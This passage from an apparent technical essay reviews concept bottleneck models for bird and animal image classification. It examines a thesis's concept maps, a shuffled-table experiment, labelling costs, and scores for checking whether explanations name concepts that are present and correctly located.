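The gradient measures how much the class score would rise if the concept score rose slightly. Suppose adding 0.01 to "stripes" adds 0.02 to the score for "zebra", while adding 0.01 to "group" adds 0.005. The gradients are 2 and 0.5, so "stripes" ranks higher. The explanation lists the few concepts with the largest gradients.

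This ranking differs from the contributions in a linear bottleneck, where each concept's weight is multiplied by its score. If the table network were a single linear layer, the gradient would be the weight, and the explanation for a class would be the same for every image. With three layers, the gradient varies from image to image, but it still isn't multiplied by the concept's score. "Horns" can therefore rank high for a photograph in which its score is low, because slightly more evidence of horns would have raised the class's score. Since the list contains only the largest gradients, the absence of a concept can never appear as a reason.

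The gradients also come entirely from the table network, which is never given an image, so the top-ranked concepts will tend to suit the predicted class whether or not the photograph shows them. In one example from the thesis, the network misclassified an antelope as a horse, with "brown", "domestic" and "chewteeth" as the top three concepts. "Domestic" suits a horse but not the antelope. Aysel found that the concepts named for wrong predictions were consistent with the table's values for the predicted classes, and counts this in the method's favour. But a ranking based on the table would be expected to produce this consistency, so it is little evidence of whether the network detected those properties in the photographs.

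Aysel makes the map without further calculation, by enlarging the concept's channel to the size of the photograph and laying it on top. The concept score is the channel's average, so the brightest cells raised it most. The maps are coarse because each cell covers an eighth of the image's width and height. The features in a cell also draw on the surrounding area, so a bright cell over the beak doesn't prove that the beak alone raised the score.

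Aysel also built a version that explains images only in words. It replaces the convolutional layer with four ordinary layers that take one list of features for the whole image. The list has no spatial grid, so this version cannot produce a map of highlighted regions.

### Accuracy

Aysel compared both versions with the same pretrained networks fine-tuned directly on the class labels.

| Model | Explanation | Animals with Attributes 2 | CUB |
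|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network | None | 95.8% | 57.2% |
| Words-only version | Concepts | 90.5% | 54.9% |
| Full version | Concepts and maps | 90.1% | 44.6% |

On the animals, the full version loses just under six percentage points, almost all of which the words-only version loses too. On the birds, it loses nearly thirteen points, ten more than the words-only version. Adding maps does not necessarily cause so large a loss. The full version has only one trainable layer, compared with four in the words-only version, and a single layer may be too simple to tell 200 similar species apart.

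The bird figures are all lower than the 70% to 80% that other researchers report for bottleneck models on CUB. Aysel used only 30% of the photographs for training, or about 18 per species, and states that the aim was to explain predictions, not maximise accuracy. All training ran on a laptop, taking 80 minutes for the full version's concept network and about 15 for the table network.

### The shuffled table

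These accuracies don't show that the network has learned what its concepts mean. Aysel shuffled the values in both tables, so that the tiger, for instance, might have its values for "ground" and "water" swapped, and then retrained everything. The table network learned the false table as quickly as the true one. The full and words-only versions both came close to their original accuracy, about 90% on the animals.

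The thesis describes this as shuffling the columns of the table. Moving whole columns would only have swapped their names, so a map labelled "stripes" might have marked horns accurately. But Aysel's tiger example and a later remark about randomising the entries between classes and concepts imply a more thorough shuffle, which broke up the groups of animals that share a property and left no column that stood for anything a person could name.

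The table network stayed accurate with random rows because it only needs each class to have a distinctive row. Six yes-or-no properties are enough to give 64 classes a different combination each, and the animal table has 85 columns of graded values for 50 classes, so random rows will almost certainly differ. They may even be easier to tell apart than true rows, since the true rows for the dolphin and the killer whale have much in common.

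This is the most important result in the thesis, and it is a reason to interpret the others cautiously. A network trained on a false table performs as well as one trained on a true table, and its explanations take the same form, a ranked list of words with a map for each. Someone who had only the accuracy and the list could not tell which network they were using. Test accuracy would probably also fail to reveal smaller errors, such as two properties mixed up for a handful of species.

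Other researchers have found much the same in quite different models, as with the random concept directions that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, cite earlier work in which replacing the concepts with random words gave similar accuracy. They also trace leakage in VLG-CBM, a bottleneck model whose labels come from an automatic object detector, to labels that depend on the image's class. Class-level labels depend only on the class. In all these cases, the last part of the network favours scores that separate the classes, and scores can do that without measuring the concepts they are named after.

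The maps did change. Aysel shows a photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird. The network trained on the true table had highlighted plausible regions for "striped belly", "rufous bill" (reddish-brown) and "grey breast". After the shuffle, the highlighted regions no longer seemed related to the bird.

One would expect this because oxen, antelopes and buffalo all have fairly similar horns, so one layer can find a visual pattern that serves for all three. A shuffled column might group the ox with the dolphin and the bat. These have no distinctive visible feature in common, so the network has to compute the score from whatever features happen to distinguish each animal. The contrast between the two sets of maps is therefore evidence for the method, and better evidence than its accuracy. But Aysel judged the contrast by eye. Counting how often the maps landed on the right body part under each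 table would have measured how much the true names contribute.

### Evidence that the words and maps are right

Most of the evidence for the maps is examples. The map for "horns" falls on the horns of an ox, an antelope and a buffalo, and the map for "rufous bill" falls on the bills of a least auklet, an Arctic tern and a kingfisher. Agreement across classes is stronger evidence than one good picture, because a network that used "horns" only as a code for "antelope" wouldn't be expected to highlight an ox's head. But Aysel chose which concepts to show in these comparisons. The thesis also includes explanations for a small number of randomly selected test photographs, but doesn't report how many of the maps are correct. Aysel later proposes scores for checking whether named concepts are present and correctly located, but applies them to post-hoc concept bottleneck models instead of this method.

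Aysel evaluated the concept scores more systematically, by averaging them over the test photographs of each animal. The five animals with the highest average for a concept are mostly sensible. For "tunnels" they are the mole, rat, hamster, mouse and weasel, and for "flippers" the killer whale, seal, blue whale, walrus and dolphin. But the grizzly bear is among the top five for "stripes", and the humpback whale for "orange". Even a sensible ranking is weak evidence that a score responds to the named feature, since a network that recognises moles can give them a high score for "tunnels" when no tunnel is visible.

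Two experiments alter the image. In one, Aysel used CycleGAN, a network that translates one kind of picture into another, to turn a zebra in a photograph into a horse. The model changed its answer from "zebra" to "horse", and the score for "stripes" fell from 2.15 to 0.41. The "stripes" map covered the zebra's body in the original, but arbitrary parts of the picture in the altered version. An ordinary fine-tuned network also recognised the horse, but its output didn't show what had changed its answer.

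The result is consistent with the score responding either to stripes or to zebras in general, because the alteration removed the stripes and the zebra together. Testing a striped animal that isn't a zebra, or a zebra with its stripes painted out but still recognisable by its shape, would distinguish the two explanations. Aysel reports the test for a single image.

The other experiment used a photograph of a grizzly bear that the model had misclassified as a polar bear, with a probability of 82% against 16% for "grizzly bear". The most important concept for "polar bear" was "white", and its map highlighted one region of the photograph. When Aysel covered that region with a brown patch, the model predicted "grizzly bear" with a probability of 91%, and the map for "brown" now highlighted the bear's head and the patch.

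Here the map showed a person where to intervene, and the intervention worked. Aysel presents this as a more intuitive alternative to correcting concept scores, since the user edits the picture itself. But the patch both hid something white and added something brown, so a brown patch elsewhere in the picture might have worked as well. Without trying one, we can't say how much the location the map highlighted mattered. As with the zebra, the test covers one photograph.

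### How much each concept reveals about the class

Aysel also compared what the concepts are worth to the people who compiled the animal table with what they are worth to the network. The measure is mutual information. Before we know anything about an image, our uncertainty about its class is the entropy

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*),

which is 5.6 bits for 50 equally common classes. Aysel turns each concept into a yes or a no with a threshold. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *a*ₖ) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *a*ₖ) is the amount by which knowing that answer reduces the uncertainty. A yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit, and does so only if it divides the images evenly.

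Aysel calculated this once from the values in the table and once from the network's concept scores on test images. A few of the 85 concepts give an idea of the results:

| Concept | Bits according to the table | Bits in the network's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Big | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Tough skin | 0.99 | under 0.01 |
| Furry | 0.76 | under 0.01 |
| Stripes | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Flies | 0.14 | 0.35 |

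According to Aysel, the network makes little use of size because the animal fills most of the frame in nearly every photograph, so an elephant looks about as big as a squirrel. That seems right, and a person compiling a table would easily overlook it. This reason doesn't explain "furry", though, because fur is visible in photographs. A threshold that almost every image exceeded would also produce a value near zero, and Aysel doesn't state which threshold the calculation used.

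The low values are also evidence about how the concept network was trained. If it had learned to reproduce the table rows, a network that recognises 90% of the animals could have predicted "tough skin" from the species, and the score would carry nearly as much information as the table. A value near zero suggests that training did not push that score towards its target, which again favours the version with class labels alone, unless the threshold explains the low value.

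Values above the table's can also indicate that a score doesn't match its concept. The bat is the only animal in the table that can fly, and a property unique to one of 50 classes yields 0.14 bits. The network's "flies" score yields 0.35 bits. A yes-or-no score can yield that much only if the smaller of its two groups contains more than 6% of the images, and bats are just one of the 50 classes. So although bats had the highest average score for "flies", the thresholded score cannot have been singling them out. Mutual information measures how well a score separates the classes, and a score can do that well while misrepresenting its named concept.

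### Context, abstract concepts and overlapping concepts

Aysel acknowledges that a score may not measure the concept it is named after, and explains why. In a dataset of hoofed animals and fish, every animal with legs also has hooves, so nothing in the training data distinguishes the two. Adding dogs and primates, which have legs without hooves, would help. Even then, a network may use legs as indirect evidence of hooves, especially if grass hides the feet. Aysel suspects this is why many of the maps cover a much larger area than the named feature.

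Aysel regards this use of context as a feature of explanation rather than a fault of the method, but it can mislead readers just as "red legs" does for the floating guillemot. Class-level labels may make the problem worse. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that when vision-language models produce concept labels, random mistakes can cancel out in training, but consistent ones, such as always labelling "sky" and "clouds" together, distort the concept. Class-level labels assign the same set of concepts to every photograph of a class, including photographs that show only one of them.

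Some concepts in the animal table, such as "domestic", "fast", "smart" and "timid", are abstract and have no location in a picture. A map for "domestic" can show where the network looked, which may be worth knowing, but nobody can judge whether it is correct. The method also treats every concept as separate, so "pointy ears" and "fluffy ears" would get unrelated channels although both describe ears. Aysel expects this to become a problem with larger sets of concepts. Elsewhere in the thesis, Aysel concedes that the maps are not always precise and can leave an explanation ambiguous.

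*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) cites two earlier studies that found that bottleneck models with class-level labels did not predict concepts from meaningful parts of the image. A handful of good maps don't rule out the same problem here.

### Measuring where the maps point

Several other methods pair named concepts with maps. *Show and Tell* (2025) builds heatmaps into a concept bottleneck model, and *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) produces a named heatmap for each concept from a pretrained network, with results for 500 ImageNet classes. The most useful comparison is an earlier paper by Xu, Xian and colleagues, *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2020). They trained a network to learn concept maps from class-level labels alone and measured whether the maps were in the right place.

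Xu and colleagues wanted to recognise species for which their network had no training photographs. The network also computes one map per concept, but it uses the map's highest value as the concept score instead of its average, so one small patch that matches well is enough for a high score. To test the maps, they drew a box where each map responded most strongly, a quarter of the bird's width and height, and checked whether it overlapped enough with the body part the concept belongs to. They took the part locations from CUB, and the network had not used them in training.

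| Network | Body parts located correctly |
|---|---|
| No concept maps, standard saliency method | 30.7% |
| Concept maps trained on the attribute-class table | 35.2% |
| With a penalty that separates body parts | 49.0% |
| With a further penalty that keeps maps compact | 52.8% |
| A different network, trained on part locations | 73.6% |

The penalty that separates body parts greatly improved the maps, while training on the table alone hardly helped. Yellow warblers have both a yellow crown and a yellow belly, so a network can use either as evidence for the other. Xu and colleagues sorted the concepts into groups by body part and penalised the network for using the same image features for different groups. Someone has to state once that "yellow crown" belongs to the head and "yellow belly" to the belly, which is far less work than labelling photographs.

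Aysel's method has no such penalty, so its maps would probably score closer to 35% than 53%. This is only a guess, because the two methods use different networks and compute the concept scores differently. The percentages also depend on how strict the test is. When Xu and colleagues used boxes about 70% of the bird's width and height, their full network was right 79% of the time.

Together, the penalties raised the share of correctly located heads from 39% to 64% and of legs from 30% to 51%, but of backs only from 25% to 31%. The full network still confused "white belly" with "white breast" in some photographs because the two usually occur together and lie side by side.

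Xu and colleagues then rounded the table's graded values, which come from averaging the labels of individual photographs, to a yes or no for each species and concept. The maps were right 52.1% of the time, down from 52.8%. However, rounding doesn't introduce the mistakes a person might make when filling in such a table from a field guide.

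## What do class-level and instance-level labels cost?

To write an attribute-class table, someone has to make one judgement for each pair of class and concept. Labelling every image separately takes one judgement for each pair of image and concept. With *C* classes, *N* images and *K* concepts, the totals are:

- class-level: *C* × *K* judgements
- instance-level: *N* × *K* judgements

### Counting the judgements

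The hours in this table are an illustration. They assume that one person makes each judgement and takes one second over it.

| | CUB | Animals with Attributes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 200 | 50 |
| Images | 11,788 | 37,322 |
| Concepts | 312 | 85 |
| Class-level judgements | 62,400 | 4,250 |
| Instance-level judgements | 3,677,856 | 3,172,370 |
| Class-level hours | 17 | 1.2 |
| Instance-level hours | 1,022 | 881 |

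Instance-level labelling takes *N*/*C* times as many judgements as class-level labelling. This ratio is the average number of images per class, which is 59 for the birds and 746 for the animals. Shortening the list of concepts reduces both counts by the same factor, but labelling fewer images narrows the gap. Aysel trained on about 18 photographs per species, and labelling only those would have taken about 18 times as many judgements as the class-level table. Checking the concepts on test photographs would then require further labels.

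Labelling time rises in proportion to the number of people who judge each entry. With three raters, labelling the birds takes 52 hours at class level and 3,065 at instance level. The two kinds of label don't need the same number of raters, though. Ten people could each fill in the whole class-level bird table in a combined 173 hours, about a sixth of the time one person would need to label every photograph once.

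One second is a reasonable guess for the time an annotator needs to answer an easy question. *What's the Point* (2015) estimates labelling time for photographs that may contain any of 20 kinds of object, and allows one second for each kind that is absent. In *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021), annotators took 0.8 to 0.9 seconds to decide whether a marked point lay on an object. Harder questions, such as whether a belly is buff, probably take longer than deciding that a photograph contains no horse.

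However, Wah and colleagues asked 28 questions per photograph, one for each group of attributes, rather than 312. That makes 330,064 questions for the whole collection, and the 1,022 hours in the table would allow 11 seconds for each. Grouping reduces the work on a class table by the same proportion, to 5,600 questions.

### What the counts leave out

A crowdworker can see that the bird in a photograph has black wings without knowing its species, but she would need to know the least auklet or look it up to fill in its row in the table. Class-level judgements are therefore slower or require better-paid people. But if an image judgement takes one second, a table entry can take up to 59 seconds for the birds, or 12 minutes for the animals, before the table costs more than labelling the images.

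The costs also differ when a dataset grows. For CUB with all 312 concepts, some typical additions would require these judgements:

| Addition | Class-level | Instance-level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 photographs of known species | 0 | 31,200 |
| A new species with 60 photographs | 312 | 18,720 |
| A new concept | 200 | 11,788 |

Under class-level labelling, new photographs of known species need no labels beyond the species name. Aysel similarly favours class-level labels because the table, once written, usually stays valid as time passes and images change. Adding a new concept means going back to every class under class-level labelling, or to every image under instance-level labelling. It is therefore worth choosing the concepts carefully before labelling starts, though this also takes work. *COCO Attributes*, which labels objects in everyday photographs, used text mining and image comparison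 tasks to settle on its 196 attributes.

When there are very few classes, a class-level table takes almost no work to fill in but is of little use. The knee x-rays have four grades and ten concepts, so a table would need 40 entries, compared with 363,690 instance-level values. But it would describe all knees of the same grade identically, and a doctor wants to know whether a particular knee has a bone spur.

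In *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability*, Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021) studied fraud detection with about 6 million online payments and 14 concepts, such as "suspicious items". A class-level table for "fraudulent" and "legitimate" would have only 28 entries, but it would give every fraudulent payment the same explanation. Labelling each payment for all 14 concepts would take 84 million judgements. People had labelled only about 1,300 payments, and Belém and colleagues consider it prohibitively slow and expensive to label even tens of thousands by hand. They had experts check a list that linked existing fraud rules to concepts, then used the rules to label the rest.

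Expert labels cost more per judgement than crowdworkers' labels. If a radiologist took ten seconds over each of the 363,690 x-ray values, she would need about 1,010 hours. Labelling would add less time if she is grading the knees anyway, because she already has to look at these features and may only need to record what she sees. She would also need a system that can store these labels. According to Belém and colleagues, many companies' systems cannot capture concept labels, and the reasoning that reviewers do record is often too unstructured to process automatically.

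### The standard bird table saved no labelling

The savings in these counts don't apply to the usual CUB table because Koh and colleagues computed it from the labels of individual photographs. Its 22,400 entries (200 species by 112 concepts) summarise 1,320,256 photograph labels, and the crowdworkers had labelled all 312 attributes, not just these 112.

The bird table with graded values comes from the same photograph labels. Aysel presents class-level labels as the cheap option, but the bird results show only that a network can learn from such a table, not that this one was cheap to make. Writing the table directly would be cheaper, but it would then contain its writer's mistakes instead of the averaged mistakes of crowdworkers.

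Crowdworkers could also label only a sample of the photographs. Labelling five of each species would take 312,000 judgements, about a twelfth of the full number, and a majority vote over the five would fill in the table. The table would be less reliable for species whose males and females differ, or for parts that are often out of sight.

The animal table is a better example of a real saving, because its values predate the photographs. But it probably took more than 4,250 judgements. Aysel credits the table to experts, and values such as 12.34 out of 100 for "gray" in the antelope's row look like averages of several people's ratings. Even if ten people rated every entry, the total would be 42,500 judgements, about one seventy-fifth of the number needed to label each photograph once.

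### What labelling has cost in practice

Few papers report how much workers were paid for concept labels or how long the labelling took. Wah and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and plotted how long they took to mark each body part, but did not report times or pay for the attributes. They spent more effort on the parts than on the attributes. Five workers marked each of the 15 parts in every photograph, or recorded it as hidden, for a total of 884,100 judgements.

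*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of pay. The researchers used the language model GPT-3 to write the concepts for a bottleneck model, at about $0.20 per class, and then paid people to check the results. These checks were for evaluation and did not supply training labels, but the task was much the same as instance-level labelling. Workers selected which of 12 pictures a phrase described. The study employed 477 people at an average of $14.50 an hour and cost $2,100 in total.

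Yang and colleagues tested up to 100 concepts from each of 35 concept sets, using two measures and three workers per concept. That works out to roughly 20,000 screens at about ten cents each, or just under one cent per picture judged. At the stated wage, a worker had about two seconds per picture. They had timed four graduate students and doubled the result to allow for less practised workers, so the students needed about one second per picture.

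At one cent per judgement, labelling every CUB photograph once would cost about $36,800, and filling in a class-level table once would cost $624. Using three workers per judgement would raise these costs to about $110,000 and $1,900. The table prices are too low because they assume that any crowdworker could fill it in. For *COCO Attributes*, which has 196 attributes and roughly 180,000 objects, one worker per judgement would cost about $350,000 without shortcuts.

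One worker per judgement may not be enough. Pairs of workers in Yang and colleagues' study agreed only 70% of the time, probably partly because some phrases were as vague as "beautiful, soft pink". The researchers also discarded 18% of the responses, mostly because the worker had selected one of two control pictures taken from other classes. Replacing discarded responses at that rate would add about 22% to the cost.

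Labels that say where something is cost far more than a yes or no. *Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* (2019) cites measured times for whole images, and Aysel and *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* give times for single objects:

| Label | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Which of 20 kinds of object are in the image | 20 seconds per image |
| The same, plus a point on each kind present | 22 seconds per image |
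| The kind of object at every pixel | 240 seconds per image |
| A box around an object | 10 seconds per object |
| An outline of an object | 78 to 79 seconds per object |

The time for a box rises to about 50 seconds if annotators must also find and name the object. Points take much less time, because an annotator who has noticed a horse needs only a moment to click on it. Outlining a single body part in every CUB photograph would take about 259 hours at 79 seconds each. For a concept-based network, such labels are mainly useful for checking which locations its maps highlight, and points are often enough for that, as in CUB.

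### Checking concepts while the model is in use

Labelling is done before anyone uses the model, but interventions take time with every image, because a person has to compare the concept scores with the picture to find the wrong ones. At one second per concept, checking all 112 scores for a single bird takes nearly two minutes.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to shorten this by putting the most useful concepts first. They build up the order one concept at a time, each time choosing the concept *c* with the highest value of

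*I*(*c*; *y*) − average of *I*(*c*; *s*) over the concepts *s* already chosen.

The first term is the mutual information between the concept and the class. The second is the concept's overlap with those already on the list, so after "red breast" the method would skip "red chest" and might choose a beak shape. The model has separate linear layers for the first 8 concepts, the first 16, and so on up to 112, all trained together. A user with little time can check the first 16 concepts and use the layer that needs only those.

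On CUB, the model identified 73.2% of the birds without help, 88.7% once the first 16 concepts had their correct values, and 98.5% after 32. Only about one in 16 of these concepts was wrong at first, so most of the user's effort would go into confirming scores that were already right. Once she has checked all 16, the layer receives information about the image only through her answers, so she has in effect identified the bird by answering 16 questions, as with a printed identification key.

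Chen and colleagues simulated these corrections with labels from the dataset and did not time anyone. The labels also seem to be class-level, because the first concept in their ranking carries as much information about the species as a yes-or-no label can, which requires all birds of a species to share the same label. The simulated user can therefore give the leg colour of a floating guillemot whose legs are hidden, whereas a real user would have to skip the question or guess.

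The saving was much smaller on LAD, a dataset with 256 concepts, where accuracy began to recover only after about 125 corrections. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, three corrections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy. But the task was to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive", and the published ranking lists "attractive" itself as the first concept, so correcting it would give the model the answer.

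Chen and colleagues also argue that the expected number of checks grows only with the logarithm of *K*. Their proof assumes that the user works through levels, each of which multiplies the number of concepts checked by *r*, and that the probability of needing level *i* shrinks in proportion to γ^(*i*−1). The expected cost is then at most proportional to

1 + *r*γ + (*r*γ)² + …

with one term per level. If *r*γ is below 1, the sum stays below a fixed limit however many concepts there are. It grows logarithmically only if *r*γ is exactly 1. Above that, it grows as *K* to the power 1 + logᵣ γ. On CUB, Chen and colleagues estimated γ at 0.9636. If each level doubles the number of concepts, the cost grows as *K*^0.95, which is hardly better than checking everything. The estimate may describe the decay from one concept to the next instead of from level to level, in which case it doesn't settle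 which of the three cases applies.

The proof also assumes that the user stops as soon as the prediction is correct, but a user who could recognise that moment would already know the species. In practice, the user would have to check a fixed number of concepts for every bird or rely on some indication of the model's uncertainty.

A user who makes 16 of these checks per photograph will have made 22,400 after 1,400 photographs, which is the number of labels needed to describe 200 species with 112 concepts each. After about 82,500 photographs, she will have made as many checks as there are labels to assign if those concepts are labelled separately in every picture in CUB.

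## How do we test whether an explanation names concepts that are in the image?

A birdwatcher can't check 112 concepts for every photograph, so she has to rely on tests researchers have already run on the model. Species accuracy isn't a suitable test, because post-hoc models with random concept directions can classify almost as well as models with real ones. Aysel and colleagues proposed three scores that test the explanations directly, and applied them to their rebuilt post-hoc concept bottleneck model for CUB, which identified 59.1% of the birds.

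### Comparing the weights with the attribute-class table

The global importance score needs no photographs. A post-hoc model has a weight *w*ⱼᵧ for each concept *j* and species *y*, and the attribute-class table has an entry *a*ⱼᵧ for the same pair. If the model uses "striped breast" as a person would, its weights should be high for species with striped breasts. Weights can take any value while the entries lie between 0 and 1, so Aysel and colleagues compare the pattern across all 200 species instead of the individual numbers. They use cosine similarity:

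global importance score of concept *j* = Σᵧ *w*ⱼᵧ*a*ⱼᵧ / ( √(Σᵧ *w*ⱼᵧ²) · √(Σᵧ *a*ⱼᵧ²) )

The result lies between −1 and 1, and doubling all the weights leaves it unchanged. Aysel and colleagues expected a meaningful model to score near 1. The scores ranged from −0.63 for "black eye" to 0.64 for "solid tail", and a fair number were negative. "Black eye" scored 0.82 when they replaced the weights with the model's average concept scores for each species, and −0.33 when they used the products of the weights and those averages.

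Some of these values look worse than they are. Suppose 20 of the 200 species have a blue crown, and a model gives "blue crown" a weight of 1 for those 20 and −1 for the other 180. This is a sensible use of the concept, but it scores only 20/(√200 · √20) ≈ 0.32. The score could reach 1 only if the model never gave "blue crown" a negative weight.

Adding the same amount to a concept's weight for every species also changes the cosine similarity score, but none of the model's predictions. The problem is worst for concepts that nearly every species has. Their table entries are almost all 1, so the score is roughly the average weight divided by the typical size of the weights. Black eyes are very common among birds, so the −0.63 is weak evidence that the model misuses them. Subtracting the average from each list before comparing them would fix both problems and turn the score into an ordinary correlation.

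### Checking whether the named concepts are present

The concept existence score tests the explanation of a single photograph. Aysel and colleagues rank the concepts by their contribution to the predicted class, which is the weight times the concept score. They then compute the share of the top *l* concepts that the dataset labels as present:

existence score = (1/*l*) · Σₛ present(*q*ₛ), for *s* = 1 to *l*

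Here *q*ₛ is the concept in place *s*, and present(*q*ₛ) is 1 if its label is "present" and 0 otherwise. One of their examples is a photograph of an American redstart, a small bird with a black throat:

| Place | Concept | Label | Existence score up to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White throat | Absent | 0 |
| 2 | White back | Absent | 0 |
| 3 | Plain head | Present | 1/3 |
| 4 | Black throat | Present | 1/2 |
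| 5 | Mainly white | Absent | 2/5 |

The score is therefore 0 for the top concept, 1/3 for the top three and 2/5 for the top five. Over the whole test set, the top concept was present in 49.3% of images. It was present in 55.4% of correctly classified images, which implies about 40% of misclassified ones. A bird has only a minority of the 112 concepts, so the top concept is present more often than one picked at random would be, but a reader who trusts it will be wrong about half the time.

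Aysel and colleagues repeated the test with two other rankings, one by weight alone and one by concept score alone:

| Ranking | Top concept, all images | Top five, all images | Top concept, correctly classified | Top five, correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 39.2% | 37.1% | 48.5% | 44.8% |
| Concept score | 84.3% | 77.2% | 85.4% | 80.7% |
| Contribution | 49.3% | 41.2% | 55.4% | 45.8% |

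The concept scores do far better than the contributions, but that doesn't make them a better explanation. A model that put "black eye" at the top of every list would get an existence score close to 100% without explaining anything. The concept scores may have a similar problem, because ranking by them does almost as well on misclassified birds (about 83%, by the same arithmetic) as on correctly classified ones. Ranking by weight has the opposite weakness, since it gives the same list for every photograph predicted to be the same species.

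Aysel and colleagues are right that contributions are the right quantity for explaining a prediction, but a positive contribution doesn't always mean that the concept is present. When a concept's weight and score are both negative, its absence contributes to the prediction, as with the guillemot's "striped belly". If "white throat" topped the redstart's list for this reason, it meant "no white throat", which is true of the bird, but the existence score would still count it as a mistake. Aysel and colleagues describe no step that excludes such concepts, so the 49.3% may be too low, and we can't tell by how much without knowing the signs of the weights and scores.

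#### Typical or visible?

The existence score depends on accurate labels. Aysel and colleagues write that it needs labels for individual images, and their formulas assume such labels. But they use the 112-concept version of CUB, whose usual labels are majority votes for each species, and they don't mention using the original labels of each photograph. If they used the majority votes, an explanation can score well by naming concepts that are typical of the species but hidden in the photograph, such as the red legs of a floating guillemot. Saralajew and colleagues found that the majority votes agree with the labels of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs.

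With majority-vote labels, the test of the ranking by weight hardly depends on the photographs. Both the list and the labels depend only on the species, so every correctly classified photograph of a species gets the same result. The 48.5% is therefore another comparison of the weights with the table.

Aysel and colleagues point out that labels for this test take little work to collect, because an annotator judges only the few concepts that the explanation names. Labelling the top five concepts for each of CUB's 5,794 test photographs would take 28,970 judgements, or about eight hours at one second each. A different model's explanations would name different concepts, though, and need new judgements.

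Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) automated this work in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*. For each of 1,000 bird photographs, they had GPT-4o, a model that accepts both images and text, judge whether the ten concepts with the largest contributions were present. They left out concepts with negative scores, which avoids the problem with the redstart. They compared their own model with VLG-CBM and with a label-free model, whose concepts come from a language model and whose training signal comes from a vision-language model.

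| Model | Present according to GPT-4o | Present according to CUB's human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free model | 44.7% | 23.7% |
| VLG-CBM | 68.2% | 55.2% |
| Jeon and colleagues' model | 76.6% | 62.8% |

The order of the models is the same in both columns, but GPT-4o's figures are 13 to 21 percentage points higher than those based on human labels. Its instructions were to be lenient and to count a concept as present when unsure, for example by accepting both "gray feather" and "brown feather" for a greyish-brown bird. Leniency may not explain the whole gap, because the comparison with human labels also used CUB's own list of concepts instead of one written by a language model. A machine judge therefore seems usable for ranking models, but its percentages shouldn't be read as the share of concepts a careful person would find.

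### Checking where the model found the concept

A concept can be present in the photograph while the model's evidence for it comes from somewhere else. To test this, Aysel and colleagues needed a map for each concept, which post-hoc models don't normally produce. Just before its last layers, an image network holds *d* grids of features, *E*₁ to *E*_d, and then averages each grid into one number. Aysel and colleagues go back to the grids and weight them by the concept's direction *v*ⱼ:

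map of concept *j* = (1/*d*) · Σₖ *v*ⱼₖ*E*ₖ

The average of this map equals the concept score up to a constant factor, so the map divides the score among the regions of the picture. They concede that it is still debatable whether the maps capture a concept's location, because the model was not trained to locate concepts.

The concept location score is the share of the top *l* concepts whose body part has its centre inside the brightest area of the map:

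location score = (1/*l*) · Σₛ inside(*q*ₛ), for *s* = 1 to *l*

CUB records the positions of body parts, not of concepts, so Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the 112 concepts to one of 12 parts. They dropped the rest, such as overall size. They also had to decide how much of the picture counts as bright, and tried three sizes. For the top concept by contribution, they found:

| Bright area, as a share of the image | Part centre inside | Uniform chance |
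|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The maps do slightly better than uniform chance at every size. Ranking by weight or by concept score changes these figures by only a few points, except at the largest size, where ranking by weight lowers the figure to 52.3%.

Uniform chance is also too easy a standard. The centre of a part always lies on the bird, and photographers tend to put the bird near the middle of the picture, so a map that highlighted the bird without distinguishing beak from tail would easily beat it. Suppose the bird fills a third of the picture. A random quarter of the bird then covers 1/12 of the picture and contains the centre of a given part about 25% of the time, nearly twice the 13.3% that the maps achieved. Aysel and colleagues don't report the score for a plain outline of the bird, and without it their results aren't evidence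 that the model distinguishes body parts. Their examples also cast doubt on this, since the map for "grey leg" covers a nuthatch's whole body and one for "blue crown" highlights the area around the leg.

In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) cropped every photograph to the bird, which removed most of the background, and enlarged all crops to the same size. They drew a box 90 pixels wide around the brightest point of each concept's map and checked whether the right body part lay inside it. If the crops had the usual width of 224 pixels, the box covered about a sixth of the picture. They averaged the results for each concept over the images that have it, then averaged across concepts, so a rare concept counts as much as a common one.

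Across eight image networks, standard concept bottleneck models located between 11.7% and 26.2% of concepts correctly, and post-hoc models between 10.7% and 46.4%. Among the standard models, the one that identified species most accurately (81.5%) had the lowest location score. Someone who chooses a model for its species accuracy may well get the one that is worst at locating concepts.

Aysel and colleagues predict that, on their scores, a standard bottleneck model trained on labels for each image would surely beat post-hoc models. Huang and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, because post-hoc models located concepts better than standard ones on all five convolutional networks they tried. However, those standard models learned from CUB's majority votes rather than from labels for each image, so the prediction remains untested.

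Huang and colleagues' own model reached between 42.4% and 70.5% without losing accuracy. It compares small regions of the image with 2,000 learned visual patterns and predicts concepts from the best matches. A penalty pushes concepts of the same body part towards the same region. But its maps come from these patterns, while the other models' maps come from Grad-CAM++, a saliency method applied after training, so some of the difference may be due to the maps rather than the models.

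A map can also score well because its bright area is large. Jeon and colleagues count every point at or above half the map's maximum as bright, however large the area becomes. On CUB, their model's bright area contained the right part 72.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the label-free model, and covered 51.2% of a box around the part, compared with 37.6%. The overlap between bright area and box, divided by the total area they cover together, was hardly better for their model (29.7%) than for the label-free model (28.3%). If we treat these averages as one typical case, their model's bright area is about 1.75 times as large, and a smaller share of it lies on the right part. The larger area would therefore explain much of the apparent gain.

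### Removing the evidence

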